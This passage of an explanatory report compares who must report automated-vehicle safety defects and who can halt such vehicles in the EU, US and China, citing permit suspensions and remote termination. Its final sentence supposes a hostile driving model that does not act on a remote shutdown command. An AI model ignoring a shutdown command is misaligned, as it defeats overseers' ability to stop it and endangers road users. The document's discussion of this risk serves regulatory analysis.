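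The same model would lead to different reports and powers elsewhere:

| Place | Who must report | Who can act against the vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The carmaker, to the approval and market surveillance authorities | The approval authority can withdraw the approval, and national authorities can restrict the vehicles or require a recall |
| United States | The manufacturer, to NHTSA, within five working days of deciding that there is a safety defect; an equipment supplier may have its own duty | NHTSA can order a recall, and a state that issues driverless permits can suspend them |
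| China | The manufacturer, to the market regulator | The market regulator can order a recall |

Only some of these powers can stop a car already on the road. Withdrawing a type approval mainly prevents new sales, and a recall can leave vehicles in use until they are repaired. The US connected-vehicle rule covers imports and sales, not cars already in use, and it would not help if the supplier were American or European. Regulators can stop a robotaxi fleet faster by suspending its permit. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, with immediate effect after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

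The operator can act sooner than any authority, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving in May 2026. For privately owned cars, the carmaker may have to switch off automated driving remotely. According to the British paper on operator risks, Regulation 185 permits this "remote termination". However, a hostile model might not act on the command.
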